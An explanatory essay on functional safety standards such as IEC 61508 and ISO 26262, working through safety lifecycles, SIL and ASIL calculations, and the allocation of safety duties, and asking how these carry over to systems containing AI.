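# Functional safety lifecycle standards as templates for allocating control over AI

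## What functional safety standards are and what it means to allocate control

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on electrical, electronic or software systems working correctly. International functional safety standards list the work that companies following them must do to keep a car, a chemical plant or a railway signal from hurting people. Engineers call this sequence of work, from first concept to decommissioning, the safety lifecycle. Someone is responsible for each piece of work, and allocation means assigning a safety requirement or duty to a particular system, person or organisation. These standards were developed for equipment whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance. Engineers now put AI into some of the same equipment, and it is an open question how far the old division of duties still works there.

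### A pressure vessel with an automatic shutdown

A standard example is a tank that holds gas under pressure. If something blocks the flow downstream, the pressure rises and the tank may burst. This potential source of harm is called the hazard. The plant's ordinary control system keeps the pressure within its normal range and handles most disturbances, and a separate shutdown system handles the rest. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes a typical shutdown system from the Norwegian offshore industry. A sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a logic unit, which compares it with a fixed limit set above the alarm level. When the reading passes the limit, the logic unit switches a small electrically operated valve, which makes the main shutdown valve close. Designers can fit the main valve with a spring so that it also closes if the power fails. In a similar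 example in Hawkins' *An Introduction to Functional Safety*, a consultancy's primer, the shutdown supplements the process controls and any mechanical relief valve.

The tank is the "equipment under control", the field's term for whatever would be dangerous without protection. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) applies the term even to traffic on a road and aircraft moving through a block of airspace. Closing the valve at high pressure is a safety function, meaning an action that brings a hazardous situation to a safe state or keeps it there. The safe state depends on the equipment. An oil and gas plant is usually safest shut down, as Lundteigen points out, while an aircraft has to keep flying to the nearest airport.

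Engineers write down safety functions precisely enough to leave little room for argument. *SIL Methodology*, a brochure from the supplier ABB, includes a worked example of a tank that vents instead of shutting its inlet. A named valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a named vessel reaches 2.6 bar. This requirement is a specification, a written statement of required behaviour against which someone can check a component, in this case with a pressure gauge and a stopwatch.

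The shutdown itself can fail in two ways. Random hardware failures come from physical wear, as when a sensor drifts or a valve seizes after years of service. Engineers can estimate the probability of these failures and guard against them with redundant parts and regular testing. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or use, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. If someone has set the pressure limit too high, adding a second sensor with the same limit doesn't help.

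Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, describes a systematic failure at a computer-controlled chemical plant. A gas valve on a reactor opened although neither the program nor an operator had commanded it, and the waste gas line ruptured and released noxious gas. The valve itself was working, so failure rates for valves could not have predicted the accident. Investigators eventually traced the fault to a missing ground connection on a circuit card. Without it, the card had no address of its own and carried out commands meant for a different card. The connection had been missing since the control system went into service six years earlier, but it did no harm until the plant entered a particular combination of states.

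Brazendale worked for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which had analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. In 15 of them the primary cause was in the specification, and in another seven it was in changes made after the system was running. Installation and commissioning, the stage at which the gas valve went wrong, accounted for two. Brazendale acknowledges that the sample is too small to be statistically significant, though studies of software faults suggest a similar pattern. If the finding is right, testing will miss many such errors, because testers compare a system with its specification, and a system that meets a wrong specification passes. Brazendale concluded that only good management of the whole course of the work prevents errors of this kind, and engineers chose the safety lifecycle as the structure for that management.

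### Three standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard, written for any industry that uses electrical, electronic or programmable systems to perform safety functions. HSE issued a booklet on microprocessors in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987. According to Brazendale, the response to those guidelines revealed a demand for a generic standard, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) took up the work. The software part first appeared in 1998, and IEC (2010) replaced it with a second edition. The final vote on part 1 of a third edition ended on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of publication. The standard deals with both random and systematic failures and grades the rigour it requires in four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4). According to the voting draft of part 1, IEC's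 *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), nobody can in general calculate how likely systematic failures are, but a company may still claim that a safety function meets its numerical target if the company has met every requirement in the standard. Industrial experience with the required techniques justifies allowing this claim, so a technology without much of that experience starts at a disadvantage.

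ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adapts the same approach to road vehicles; Lundteigen cites the 2018 edition. It covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. A manufacturer begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, which lists and rates what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle and yields safety goals. The remaining parts of the standard contain requirements for avoiding and controlling the random hardware failures and systematic failures that could violate those goals, graded by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. Applying the standard means assuming that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. ISO 26262 therefore covers a brake controller that stops responding because a chip has failed, but not whether the car should brake in a given situation.

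ISO 21448 addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm from a system that has no fault but whose specification or performance is insufficient. For example, a camera and its software may run exactly as built and still fail to detect a pedestrian at dusk. ISO (2022) published the standard in June 2022, replacing a preliminary specification from 2019, and extended it to every level of driving automation. ISO's examples include functions that misperceive the surroundings or handle variation in sensor input poorly, and decision algorithms that behave unexpectedly. ISO specifically mentions machine learning as an area where these problems matter. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while an assistance system steers. It excludes deliberate abuse, cyberattacks, and long-established functions such as airbags.

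The division between the two car standards is less clear than this suggests. ISO concedes that an insufficient specification could be described as a systematic fault, but it keeps the two separate because they need different countermeasures. Fowler makes a related point about the general standard, arguing that even a safety function that never fails removes only as much risk as its design allows, and that parts of the transport industry have concentrated on reliability and paid too little attention to how much risk the design can remove.

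### What force the standards have

Committees of experts from the national standards bodies of interested countries write these documents, and IEC publishes them as recommendations. IEC does not certify products, and the foreword to the draft third edition excludes all liability for IEC, its staff and its committee experts, so the people who assign the duties take on none of them. Independent companies, including the TÜV testing organisations, do the certification.

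In the European Union, authorities presume that a product meets the law if its manufacturer followed a standard listed in the Official Journal. The safety equipment maker Pilz notes in *EN IEC 61508* that the European version of IEC 61508 is not listed there. Companies still use the standard widely, particularly for complex software and electronics where a failure would be serious, according to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025).

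In Britain, a voluntary standard has gained legal importance without becoming compulsory. HSE expects operators of hazardous plants to adopt good practice "so far as is reasonably practicable", and inspectors need something to compare a plant with when they apply that phrase. In its *Discipline guidance* on existing plants, HSE recognises IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, as relevant good practice when judging whether a company has complied with the law. The owner of an old plant need not rebuild it to the new standard, but should compare the plant with the standard and close the gap, even if only partly, where practicable. In another page of the guidance, on full assessments, HSE also allows an "equivalent standard", which may be the company's own.

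At a seminar described in Process Engineering's *Safety standards*, a delegate complained that some inspectors were treating IEC 61508 "as a de facto regulation" and applying it to older installations that they had already accepted as safe. Felix Redmill of Newcastle University replied that HSE neither demands the standard nor gives particular credit to a company for claiming to use it, and that its duty is to look for best practice and adequate reduction of risk. Both descriptions seem fair, since a company can use another approach but must then show that it is as good. What is reasonably practicable also changes as techniques improve, according to The 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Systems* (2023). A plant that satisfied an inspector when it opened may therefore fall short decades later even if nothing in it has changed. The regulator also helped shape the standard,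 since its 1987 guidelines led to the international work.

### Control that does not wait for the operator

A person watching the gauge could be given the job of keeping the tank safe. According to HSE's *Control systems*, assessors typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten when required to act. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to one in a hundred. Even the lowest grade of automatic safety function must fail less often than one time in ten.

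The standards give operators a role, but other people do most of the work, and they do it earlier. ABB's brochure describes the usual division of responsibility. The company that will run the plant identifies the hazards, specifies the safety functions and sets the level of rigour. The supplier designs and installs a system that achieves it. The plant company then operates and maintains the system and is responsible for modifications, possibly for decades. By the time an alarm sounds in the control room, many people have already decided what the limit is, which valve moves and how often to test it.

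This is why the standards interest people who study control over AI, much of whose work uses the idea of meaningful human control. The idea came out of the debate on autonomous weapons and holds that people, not computers, should remain in control of important decisions and morally responsible for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned this idea into two necessary conditions. Tracking requires that the system respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the final effect. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system can understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them, given their role, for what it does. The shutdown valve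 plausibly meets both conditions. It closes exactly when people have reason to want it closed, and its pressure limit was set by an engineer who knew how much pressure the tank could withstand and who would face questions if it burst.

Neither condition mentions the operator at the last moment. Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a human must make a decision close to the time of each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree because they think control in the morally relevant sense can work through technology and from a distance in space and time. Later writers have attributed control to more people. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, counts vehicle designers, regulators and society at large among those who control an automated car, at a greater distance than the driver, and criticizes an earlier framework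 for weapons for including hardly anyone but the operator. A safety lifecycle seems to put this idea into practice through defined roles and documentation. Whether carrying out an assigned task amounts to control, or makes anyone responsible, is disputed.

### What AI may fail to supply

Functional safety standards may not carry over to AI unchanged. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, observe that societies have found morally acceptable arrangements for technology in medicine and aviation, but that these do not readily extend to AI. Their reasons are that AI systems learn, may be hard for even their programmers to explain, affect many people who never chose to use them, and make decisions with little supervision.

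Learned components and general-purpose AI models raise the difficulty in different places. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the case of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures without error, but it was relying on snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Reviewers could not have struck out that rule because nobody had written it. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task, and people put it to uses its developer did not choose.

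In the tank example, each person works with something a colleague has handed over. The hazard analyst starts from a vessel of known strength in a known plant and gives the designer a dangerous pressure. The designer gives the tester a limit and a deadline in seconds, and the operator receives a system whose limits are in writing. With a learned component, the tester may get no usable specification, because it is hard to write down what a pedestrian looks like the way one writes down 2.6 bar. With a general-purpose model, the trouble starts sooner, because the analyst does not know what the model will be connected to or whom it could hurt. For each duty in the lifecycle, one therefore has to ask what its holder needs from the previous phase and whether anyone can still provide it once the system contains AI.

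## The IEC 61508 lifecycle, phase by phase

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into sixteen phases, each of which starts from documents produced in an earlier one. The 1997 draft of the first edition lists the objective, inputs and outputs of every phase. The 2010 edition also has sixteen phases, but it makes writing the requirements for the electronic safety system a separate phase. A company may follow a different lifecycle if it specifies that lifecycle during planning and meets all of the standard's objectives and requirements. Projects also repeat phases far more often than the official diagram shows, and IEC regards this repetition as essential.

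IEC leaves the companies involved to decide who does what. *Understanding Safety Life Cycles* (Barbour, 2013) describes much the same division of work as ABB's brochure. Barbour, who works for Pepperl+Fuchs, a supplier of equipment for these systems, adds that expert consultants probably help the plant owner with the early analysis and that contractors help build the system and later run it. One of the contractors is usually an integrator, a company that assembles a complete safety system from parts that equipment makers sell.

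| Phases (2010 numbering) | What goes in | What comes out | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and scope (1–2) | Available information on the equipment, its site and the law | A description of the equipment and its surroundings, and a boundary for the analysis | Plant owner with consultants |
| Hazard and risk analysis (3) | The description and boundary | Hazards, the event sequences that lead to them, and their risks | Plant owner with consultants |
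| Overall safety requirements and allocation (4–5) | The hazard and risk analysis | Safety functions, the risk reduction each must achieve, and the system that will perform each one | Plant owner with consultants |
| Planning (6–8) | The overall safety requirements | Plans for operation and maintenance, validation, and installation and commissioning | Plant owner with contractors and suppliers |
| System safety requirements (9) | The allocation | A specification for each electronic safety system | Plant owner with integrator |
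| Realisation (10–11) | The specification | The safety system and other protective measures, with confirmation that each meets its requirements | Integrator and equipment makers |
| Installation, commissioning and validation (12–13) | The plans, the finished system and the overall safety requirements | A working system, with confirmation that it meets the overall requirements | Plant owner with contractors |
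| Operation, modification and decommissioning (14–16) | The maintenance plan, and authorised requests for change or closure | Continued safety, and a dated record of tests, faults, repairs and changes | Plant owner with contractors |
| Functional safety assessment (alongside all phases) | Access to all the people, documents and equipment | A recommendation to accept, accept with qualifications, or reject | Independent assessor |

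### From a busy road to a list of safety functions

Fowler illustrates the early phases with the problem of getting pedestrians safely across a busy road. In the concept phase, engineers learn enough about the equipment under control and its surroundings for everyone else to do their work. Fowler treats the flow of traffic as the equipment because it endangers the pedestrians. The drivers, who mostly obey signs and try not to hit people, are its control system. On a quiet road, the drivers alone may keep the risk tolerable. The engineers also need to know the width of the road, the speed limit, the typical weather, whether there is a school or hospital nearby, and how mobile the pedestrians are.

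Next, the team sets the scope of the analysis. Fowler suggests covering only hazards that traffic causes within a designated crossing area, which leaves out collisions between vehicles.

The hazard and risk analysis must then cover all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults and misuse, with particular attention to unusual modes of operation. For each hazardous event, the analysts work out what could lead to it, how likely it is and what harm it could do. They must also write down their assumptions, including any credit they give to human intervention. Fowler's main hazard is that drivers of moving vehicles and pedestrians intend to occupy the same piece of road at the same time. Two others are a driver failing to avoid a stray pedestrian and a pedestrian failing to notice a vehicle.

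Someone has to maintain the analysis after this phase until decommissioning, and the team must do a further analysis if a later decision changes its basis. IEC gives the example of a valve that analysts expect to fail either open or closed. When engineers examine the detailed design of its control system, they may find that the valve can also oscillate, which starts a new sequence of events leading to harm.

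In the overall safety requirements, the team states what must happen in response to each hazard without choosing a technology. Fowler derives the requirement by stating the opposite of the main hazard: the safety function must separate pedestrians from moving traffic in time, space or both. A footbridge, an underpass or a set of signals would satisfy this. The team also decides how much risk the function must remove.

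The team chooses between these solutions in the allocation phase. A footbridge separates people from cars in space and needs no electronics, while signals separate them in time. The team must consider not only cost but also the skills and resources that will be available in every later phase. IEC warns that people often underestimate the implications of complex technology, which requires more competence at every stage from specification to maintenance, and that a simpler solution may work equally well. A town that could not maintain signals properly would have a good reason to build the bridge.

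### From plans to a maintenance instruction

Suppose the town chooses signals. Before anyone builds them, the team uses the overall requirements to write plans for installing, validating, operating and maintaining them. The validation plan specifies who will do the tests, in what environment, and what counts as a pass. Defining a pass this early makes it harder to change the definition later to suit what the supplier delivers. The people who will maintain the system must agree to the maintenance plan, so they have some say before the design is complete.

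The system requirements describe in detail how the signals behave. In Fowler's version, a pedestrian presses a button, the system waits for a set time and stops the traffic, and after a further delay it lets pedestrians cross. It warns them before their time runs out and then stops them. The crossing period must suit the number and physical abilities of the people likely to use it, and people with impaired sight or hearing must be able to tell when to cross. Pedestrians and vehicles must never have a "go" signal at the same time.

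Fowler's example ends with the specification. To meet that last requirement, an integrator might add a separate monitor on the lamp circuits that turns every signal to "stop" if it detects two conflicting "go" signals. The integrator's engineers would verify the monitor against its specification on a test bench. At the finished crossing, a validation team would deliberately create a conflict and record the result, the version of the requirements they used, and the calibration of their instruments.

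The monitor could later fail without anyone noticing, because a crossing with a failed monitor looks like one with a working monitor. IEC notes that most electronic safety systems have some failures that only routine testing reveals, and that a system will fall short of its required integrity if the tests are too infrequent. The technician therefore has instructions to close the crossing at a stated interval, simulate a conflict, confirm that all signals turn to "stop" within the specified time, restore normal operation and log the result. The technician closes the crossing because the test may temporarily disable the protection. For the same reason, the maintenance plan has to cover when staff may bypass a safety function and who can authorise it.

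A technician can follow this instruction without reading the hazard analysis. If the documents are in order, though, anyone who wonders why the test exists can trace it back through the specification and the allocation to the hazard of cars and pedestrians using the same piece of road at once. USPAS's *Controlling Risks* (2012), a set of slides from a course on safety systems, includes a validation question about whether anyone has created and verified the maintenance procedures. A hurried project team could easily leave these procedures until after opening day.

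During operation, the owner keeps a dated log of tests, faults and each time the safety system had to act. A modification can begin only after an authorised request, and an analysis of its likely effects determines how far back in the lifecycle the work must go. The same applies to decommissioning, where the analysis must also cover neighbouring equipment.

### Named people, documents and checks

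Functional safety management runs in parallel with all sixteen phases. An organisation with overall responsibility for a phase must identify the people, departments and other organisations that carry out and review the work, and must tell those with management duties what they are responsible for. It needs procedures for ensuring that people are competent in the activities they are accountable for, analysing hazardous incidents, and deciding who may approve a modification. It also needs a way to identify every hardware and software part and keep unauthorised ones out of service. Suppliers must deliver what the organisation specified and have a suitable quality management system.

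The people who hold these duties pass information to each other through documents. After each phase, the documentation must contain enough information for others to carry out the later phases and check the work. It must be accurate, concise and easy for its users to understand, and it must carry version numbers. According to IEC, each party needs to hold only the information necessary for its own activity. This is sensible on a project with dozens of firms, but it means that a project can comply without anyone having read the whole chain from hazard to maintenance instruction. That is a little worrying if the lifecycle is meant to satisfy the tracing condition, which requires a person who understands the system.

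Several kinds of check apply to the work:

- Verification takes place in every phase. Reviews, analyses or tests must show that the output meets the phase's objectives and requirements.
- Validation compares the installed system with the overall safety requirements.
- Audits take place periodically and establish whether people are following the planned procedures.
- Functional safety assessment produces a judgement on the safety that the system has actually achieved.

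Assessors have the widest remit. They consider the work from every phase and may talk to anyone involved. They must also examine tools such as compilers, since a faulty tool can put a fault into a sound design. They may report after each phase or after several, but at least one assessment must take place before the hazards are present, which for the pressure vessel means before gas enters the tank.

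### Independence and competence

The functional safety assessor may be an independent person, department or organisation. In its 1997 draft, IEC set the minimum level of independence by the severity of a failure's consequences. For design and construction of the electronic system, the minimum depends on the highest safety integrity level among the system's functions. A company that uses less independence than IEC highly recommends should record its reasons. Where the tables leave a choice between two levels of independence, complexity, novelty and a lack of experience with similar designs all favour the higher one. A small firm may have to hire outsiders, while a large one may use its own specialists as the "independent organisation" if their management and resources are separate from the development team's.

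It makes sense to require more independence as the stakes rise, because much of the checking depends on judgement. A reviewer who shares the designer's misunderstanding of a requirement will probably approve the resulting mistake, and a reviewer who reports to the same manager is under pressure from the same deadline. An outside assessor may cost more than the extra scrutiny is worth when the worst outcome is a minor injury, but the expense is easily justified when a missed error could kill many people. At a higher integrity level, the company also makes a stronger claim, much of which nobody can test directly.

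The third edition extends these rules. In 1997, IEC said only that the right degree of independence for verification would depend on factors such as project size and novelty, and that industry standards might specify it. In the 2010 edition, the tables of minimum independence apply only to functional safety assessment. IEC's February 2025 draft has a new Annex B, binding on companies that claim conformity, with separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. The draft also gives audits their own clause.

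The standard has treated competence less consistently. The 1997 draft included an annex on the competence of persons, but only as guidance, and the 2010 edition has no such annex. IEC's summary of the version that went to the final vote in November 2026 lists "more detailed requirements on competence of people" as a significant change, an item missing from the equivalent list in the 2025 draft. The wording of the scope also changed slightly. IEC described the lifecycle as a "technical framework" for safety activities in 2010 and as an "organisational framework" in the 2025 draft. The newer term seems more accurate, since so much of the document is about who must do what.

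### Why process stands in for measurement

The lifecycle requires so many signed reviews, even though a review cannot itself stop a car, because engineers have no good way to measure how likely a systematic failure is. The harm from a mistake depends on how often certain conditions arise, usually ones nobody thought about, like those that exposed the missing ground connection at Brazendale's chemical plant.

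Testing could in principle reveal such mistakes, but it would take impractically long at the higher grades. A SIL 4 function that operates continuously must have, on average, less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait for random hardware failures, but it helps much less with systematic failures, because every copy contains the same mistake and none will reveal it unless the test happens to include the conditions that trigger it.

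In 1997 IEC acknowledged that companies could quantify only the hardware side and would have to rely on qualitative techniques and judgement for the rest. This is why companies may claim the whole numerical target once they have met every requirement, as IEC's 2010 edition already allowed. The argument is by induction that past projects using these methods had acceptably few systematic failures, so a new project using them probably has acceptably few too. Such experience is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but much better than no evidence.

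Two other IEC rules fit this reading of process as a substitute for measurement. A company may skip some requirements for a simple system with a dependable field record if it can justify doing so. Under the 1997 draft, however, a company could not rely on process alone if a single SIL 4 system provided all the protection. It had to either demonstrate explicitly, by analysis and testing, that the system met its failure target, or show extensive operating experience with the components in a similar environment, along with sufficient data on hardware failures.

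A company could follow every step and still build something dangerous, and no amount of documentation rules this out. How much this matters depends on whether the required methods address the mistakes that engineers actually make with a given technology. Reviews, coding rules and version control address misread requirements, programming errors and untested changes, which are common in conventional software. If a new technology fails in other ways, a team could apply the same methods perfectly and learn little about its safety.

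### Three assumptions

The sequence depends on people being able to list the hazards before the system is built. IEC allows for engineers to discover some hazards later, as in the oscillating valve example, but there they find the new hazard by examining a design for known equipment. Fowler's list is short because the crossing has one purpose and stands in one place. Barbour considers hazard and risk analysis one of the most difficult steps even in process plants, particularly when the process is new.

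People must also be able to check each phase's output against its input. This is straightforward for most of the crossing's phases. An engineer can compare the rule against conflicting signals with the requirement to separate people from traffic, then compare the circuit with the rule, and then watch the lamps. The check on the list of hazards is weaker, because there is no earlier document that could prove the list complete. Every later check relies on someone having written a requirement that a finished part can clearly pass or fail, like the rule against conflicting signals.

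Finally, the system has to stay as it was at validation until someone decides to change it. Parts wear out, but testing and repair are meant to restore them to the validated condition, and any deliberate change needs an authorised request. The surroundings are harder to control. If a care home opens next to the crossing, a walking time that suited commuters may be too short for the new residents, although every component works as before. IEC 61508 partly addresses this by listing a change in the equipment's use as a reason to request a modification. Owners must also compare the rates of failures and demands in service with those the designers assumed. But at the crossing those rates could look normal, and the town would learn of the problem only if somebody watched people trying to cross.

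## How risk is turned into numerical targets and divided among systems and people

In the allocation phase, the team gives each safety function a task and a numerical target. For example, if the task is to close a shutdown valve at high pressure, the team must also decide how often the valve may fail to close. IEC 61508 expresses this as a target failure measure, the highest average probability or frequency of dangerous failure allowed for the function. Each safety integrity level covers a tenfold range of these values.

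| SIL | Low demand: dangerous failures per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The middle column is for functions that plant events trigger no more than once a year. The right-hand column is for functions that must act more often or run continuously, such as a car's steering control.

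IEC also limits the reliability a company may claim for any single electronic safety system, regardless of its engineers' own estimate. The limits are 10⁻⁵ failures per demand (one in 100,000) and 10⁻⁹ per hour (one in a billion hours). IEC considers this about the best that fairly complex systems can achieve at present, but accepts that a simple design might do better. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) notes that some industries exclude SIL 4 altogether because they find it unrealistic to build and run a function at that level. Railway signalling, however, relies on SIL 4 because few other systems can help reduce the risk.

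The SIL also sets how strictly engineers should work, which a probability alone cannot do, and for programmers this is its main practical effect. For example, IEC highly recommends automated checks for error-prone programming features at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but makes no such recommendation at the lower levels. ABB lets customers program its safety controller with one kind of flow chart for functions up to SIL 2, but not for SIL 3.

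### From a tolerable accident rate to a SIL

Suppose that the pressure in the tank from the earlier example rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. A mechanical relief valve should release the gas, but it fails once in every 100 demands. Without a shutdown function, the tank would burst at a rate of

0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ per year,

or once in a thousand years. If the owner will tolerate only 5 × 10⁻⁶ bursts a year, the shutdown function has to make up the difference:

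5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻³.

The function may therefore fail in at most one of every 200 demands, which is in the range for SIL 2. The specification needs to state this limit as well as the SIL, because a function that failed nine times in 1,000 demands could also hold a SIL 2 certificate but would leave the tank bursting almost twice as often as the owner can accept.

The tolerable rate is an input to the calculation. IEC does not specify which SIL each function needs, and according to Lundteigen, authorities, companies or society set the criteria for acceptable risk. The offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years, and typically allows each cause a tenth of that frequency or less. Lundteigen says such thresholds are hard to set because they imply that some deaths are acceptable. The choice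 of threshold probably matters more than anything the engineers do afterwards. For example, SIL 1 would be enough if the owner accepted 5 × 10⁻⁵ bursts a year.

The other inputs can also be uncertain. A handbook table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses one failure in 100 as a screening value for relief valves, but the published figures it summarises range from one in ten to one in 100,000. The shutdown function in this example would need SIL 3 if the relief valve failed one time in ten. If the valve failed only one time in 100,000, it would keep the tank within the tolerable rate by itself, and the owner would not need a shutdown function. The table includes a warning that a valve's effectiveness can depend heavily on the service it is in, so an analyst should seek local evidence before relying on a favourable number.

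Multiplying the two failure probabilities also assumes that the relief valve and the shutdown function fail independently. If a solid deposit blocked both the relief valve and the pipe to the pressure sensor in one of every 1,000 demands, the tank would burst at least once in 10,000 years, 20 times the tolerable rate. Improving the logic unit or the shutdown valve would not prevent these bursts. As Fowler reads the standard, if a team cannot show that the systems behind one safety function are independent, it must give them all the highest SIL that any of them needs.

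### Credit for the control system and the operator

Process companies often do this arithmetic in a workshop, using a method called layers of protection analysis. For each cause of an accident, the participants write down how often it occurs and multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer fails. Layers can include the ordinary control system, electronic safety functions and mechanical devices.

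According to Lundteigen, analysts may assume at best that the ordinary control system fails to stop one dangerous event in ten, and they give it no credit for reducing risk if it caused the event. Assuming a lower figure would mean claiming SIL 1 performance from a system that nobody built to SIL 1. IEC applies the same principle to how often the control system fails dangerously. Fowler explains that if a company claims fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for a control function, it must treat the control system as a safety system and meet all the requirements of the corresponding SIL.

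People can also be credited with part of the risk reduction. Suppose the team assumes that an operator who hears the alarm will shut the inlet by hand nine times out of ten. The shutdown function may then fail in one in 20 demands instead of one in 200, so its grade falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1 and the supplier has less work to do. This is reasonable only if the alarm has its own sensor and the operator has time to act. It also makes staffing and training part of the safety argument, so a manager who later removes the night shift operator is in effect making a safety modification.

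### Why the demand rate matters

Analysts can pick the wrong column of the SIL table if they do not know how often the function will have to act. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula for a simple safety function with no redundant channels:

H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2)).

H is the rate of accidents, λ the rate at which the function fails dangerously, D the rate of demands and T the time between tests. In King's example, a function fails once in 25 years and is tested every year. A failure stays hidden for six months on average, so the function is unavailable about 2% of the time. With one demand every ten years, an accident happens about once in 500 years.

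If there are 100 demands a year, multiplying by the 2% probability of failure per demand predicts two accidents a year, which makes no sense for a function that fails only once in 25 years. A demand arrives within days of almost any failure, before a technician can find the fault. Accidents therefore happen about as often as the function fails, so the relevant target is a frequency of failure rather than a probability per demand.

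King describes an oil and gas project in which analysts expected a safety function protecting a drum from excess pressure to be low-demand. Staff with experience of similar plants told them to expect about 22 demands a year. Because of two backup devices and other circumstances, only one in 50,000 failures of the function would lead to an explosion, so it could fail once in 20 years and still meet the target of one explosion in a million years, which corresponds to SIL 1. The low-demand method would have led to SIL 2, at unnecessary extra cost. That mistake would have been on the safe side, but the analysts avoided it only because they asked people who knew how the plant behaved.

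### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

ISO 26262 derives its grades from three ratings that the manufacturer gives each hazardous event, for severity, exposure and controllability, rather than from a tolerable accident rate. Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 for events that people can generally control to C3 for events difficult or impossible to control.

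*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives a simple rule that reproduces the standard's table. If none of the three ratings is zero, their sum determines the level. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or any rating of zero, calls only for "quality management", meaning normal good engineering practice.

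Suppose a steering fault could send a car off a highway fast enough to kill the occupants. The severity is S3, and because highway driving is common, the exposure is E4. If drivers could hardly prevent the crash, the controllability is C3, and the total of 10 gives ASIL D. If the manufacturer decides that drivers could easily correct the steering, the controllability is C1, and the total of 8 gives ASIL B. Severity and exposure are the same in both cases, so the manufacturer has less to do only because it expects the driver to correct the fault.

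According to Schildbach, the target for random hardware failures is 10 per billion hours at ASIL D and 100 at ASIL B. A manufacturer that wants to rely on a component's past use instead of the normal development process must show fewer than one incident per billion hours for ASIL D and fewer than 100 for ASIL B. Schildbach describes these rates as development goals and says that finished systems usually perform much better.

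The controllability rating thus allocates some of the risk reduction to the driver, though the standard does not call this an allocation. This makes sense for conventional cars, where a driver with both hands on the wheel corrects many small faults and treating every fault as uncontrollable would waste effort. But the driver's position is unlike anyone else's in the lifecycle. Maintenance staff at a plant must agree to the maintenance plan, whereas a driver has probably never heard of the controllability rating. The manufacturer bases that rating on an average driver in suitable condition with standard training.

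### When nobody is driving

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, tested this part of the standard in a 2018 study of a generic system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The analysts identified five hazards and rated each at different levels of driving automation. At Level 1 the system only assists with steering. At Level 2 the car controls both steering and speed while the driver supervises, and at Levels 4 and 5 there may be no driver.

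At Level 2 with an attentive driver, the analysts rated four of the hazards ASIL B, including too little steering and an unexpected loss of the system. All four rose to ASIL D when the analysts assumed an inattentive driver, and they stayed there at every higher level of automation. The remaining hazard, too much steering, was ASIL D throughout. In this hazard the system actively drives the car out of its lane, and the analysts assumed no limit on how hard it could steer.

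NHTSA had good reason to consider an inattentive driver, since there had been several reports of drivers misusing Level 2 systems despite warnings in the owner's manual. One study the analysts cite found that distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after an alert, while others suggest a driver needs around ten seconds to refocus on the road. A car at 100 km/h covers about 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and almost 280 metres in ten. The analysts reserved the lower grades for systems that ensure the driver stays engaged, so a manufacturer can justify less rigour in the steering system by monitoring the driver.

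That solution can create its own hazard. The analysts assumed that a Level 1 or Level 2 system switches itself off when it detects an inattentive driver, as products then on sale did. They listed this as an unsafe action because it could leave neither the driver nor the system steering. Schildbach sees a more general problem with switching off, because the methods in ISO 26262 mostly assume that a car becomes safe when a faulty function stops. That is true if a driver is ready to take over, but an automated car has to keep working after a fault. Schildbach expected the 2018 edition to address this.

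NHTSA found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate controllability for automated vehicles. It chose C3 for Levels 4 and 5, partly because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals. Schildbach likewise expects the rating to rise to C3 from Level 3 up. This choice is cautious, but ISO's definition of controllability doesn't require it. The definition refers to the "persons involved", who according to NHTSA can include passengers and people near the vehicle. A manufacturer could therefore argue for a lower rating on the grounds that other drivers will brake or pedestrians will jump out of the way. That would assign part of the job of preventing a crash to people who never agreed to it and may not know that the car has no driver.

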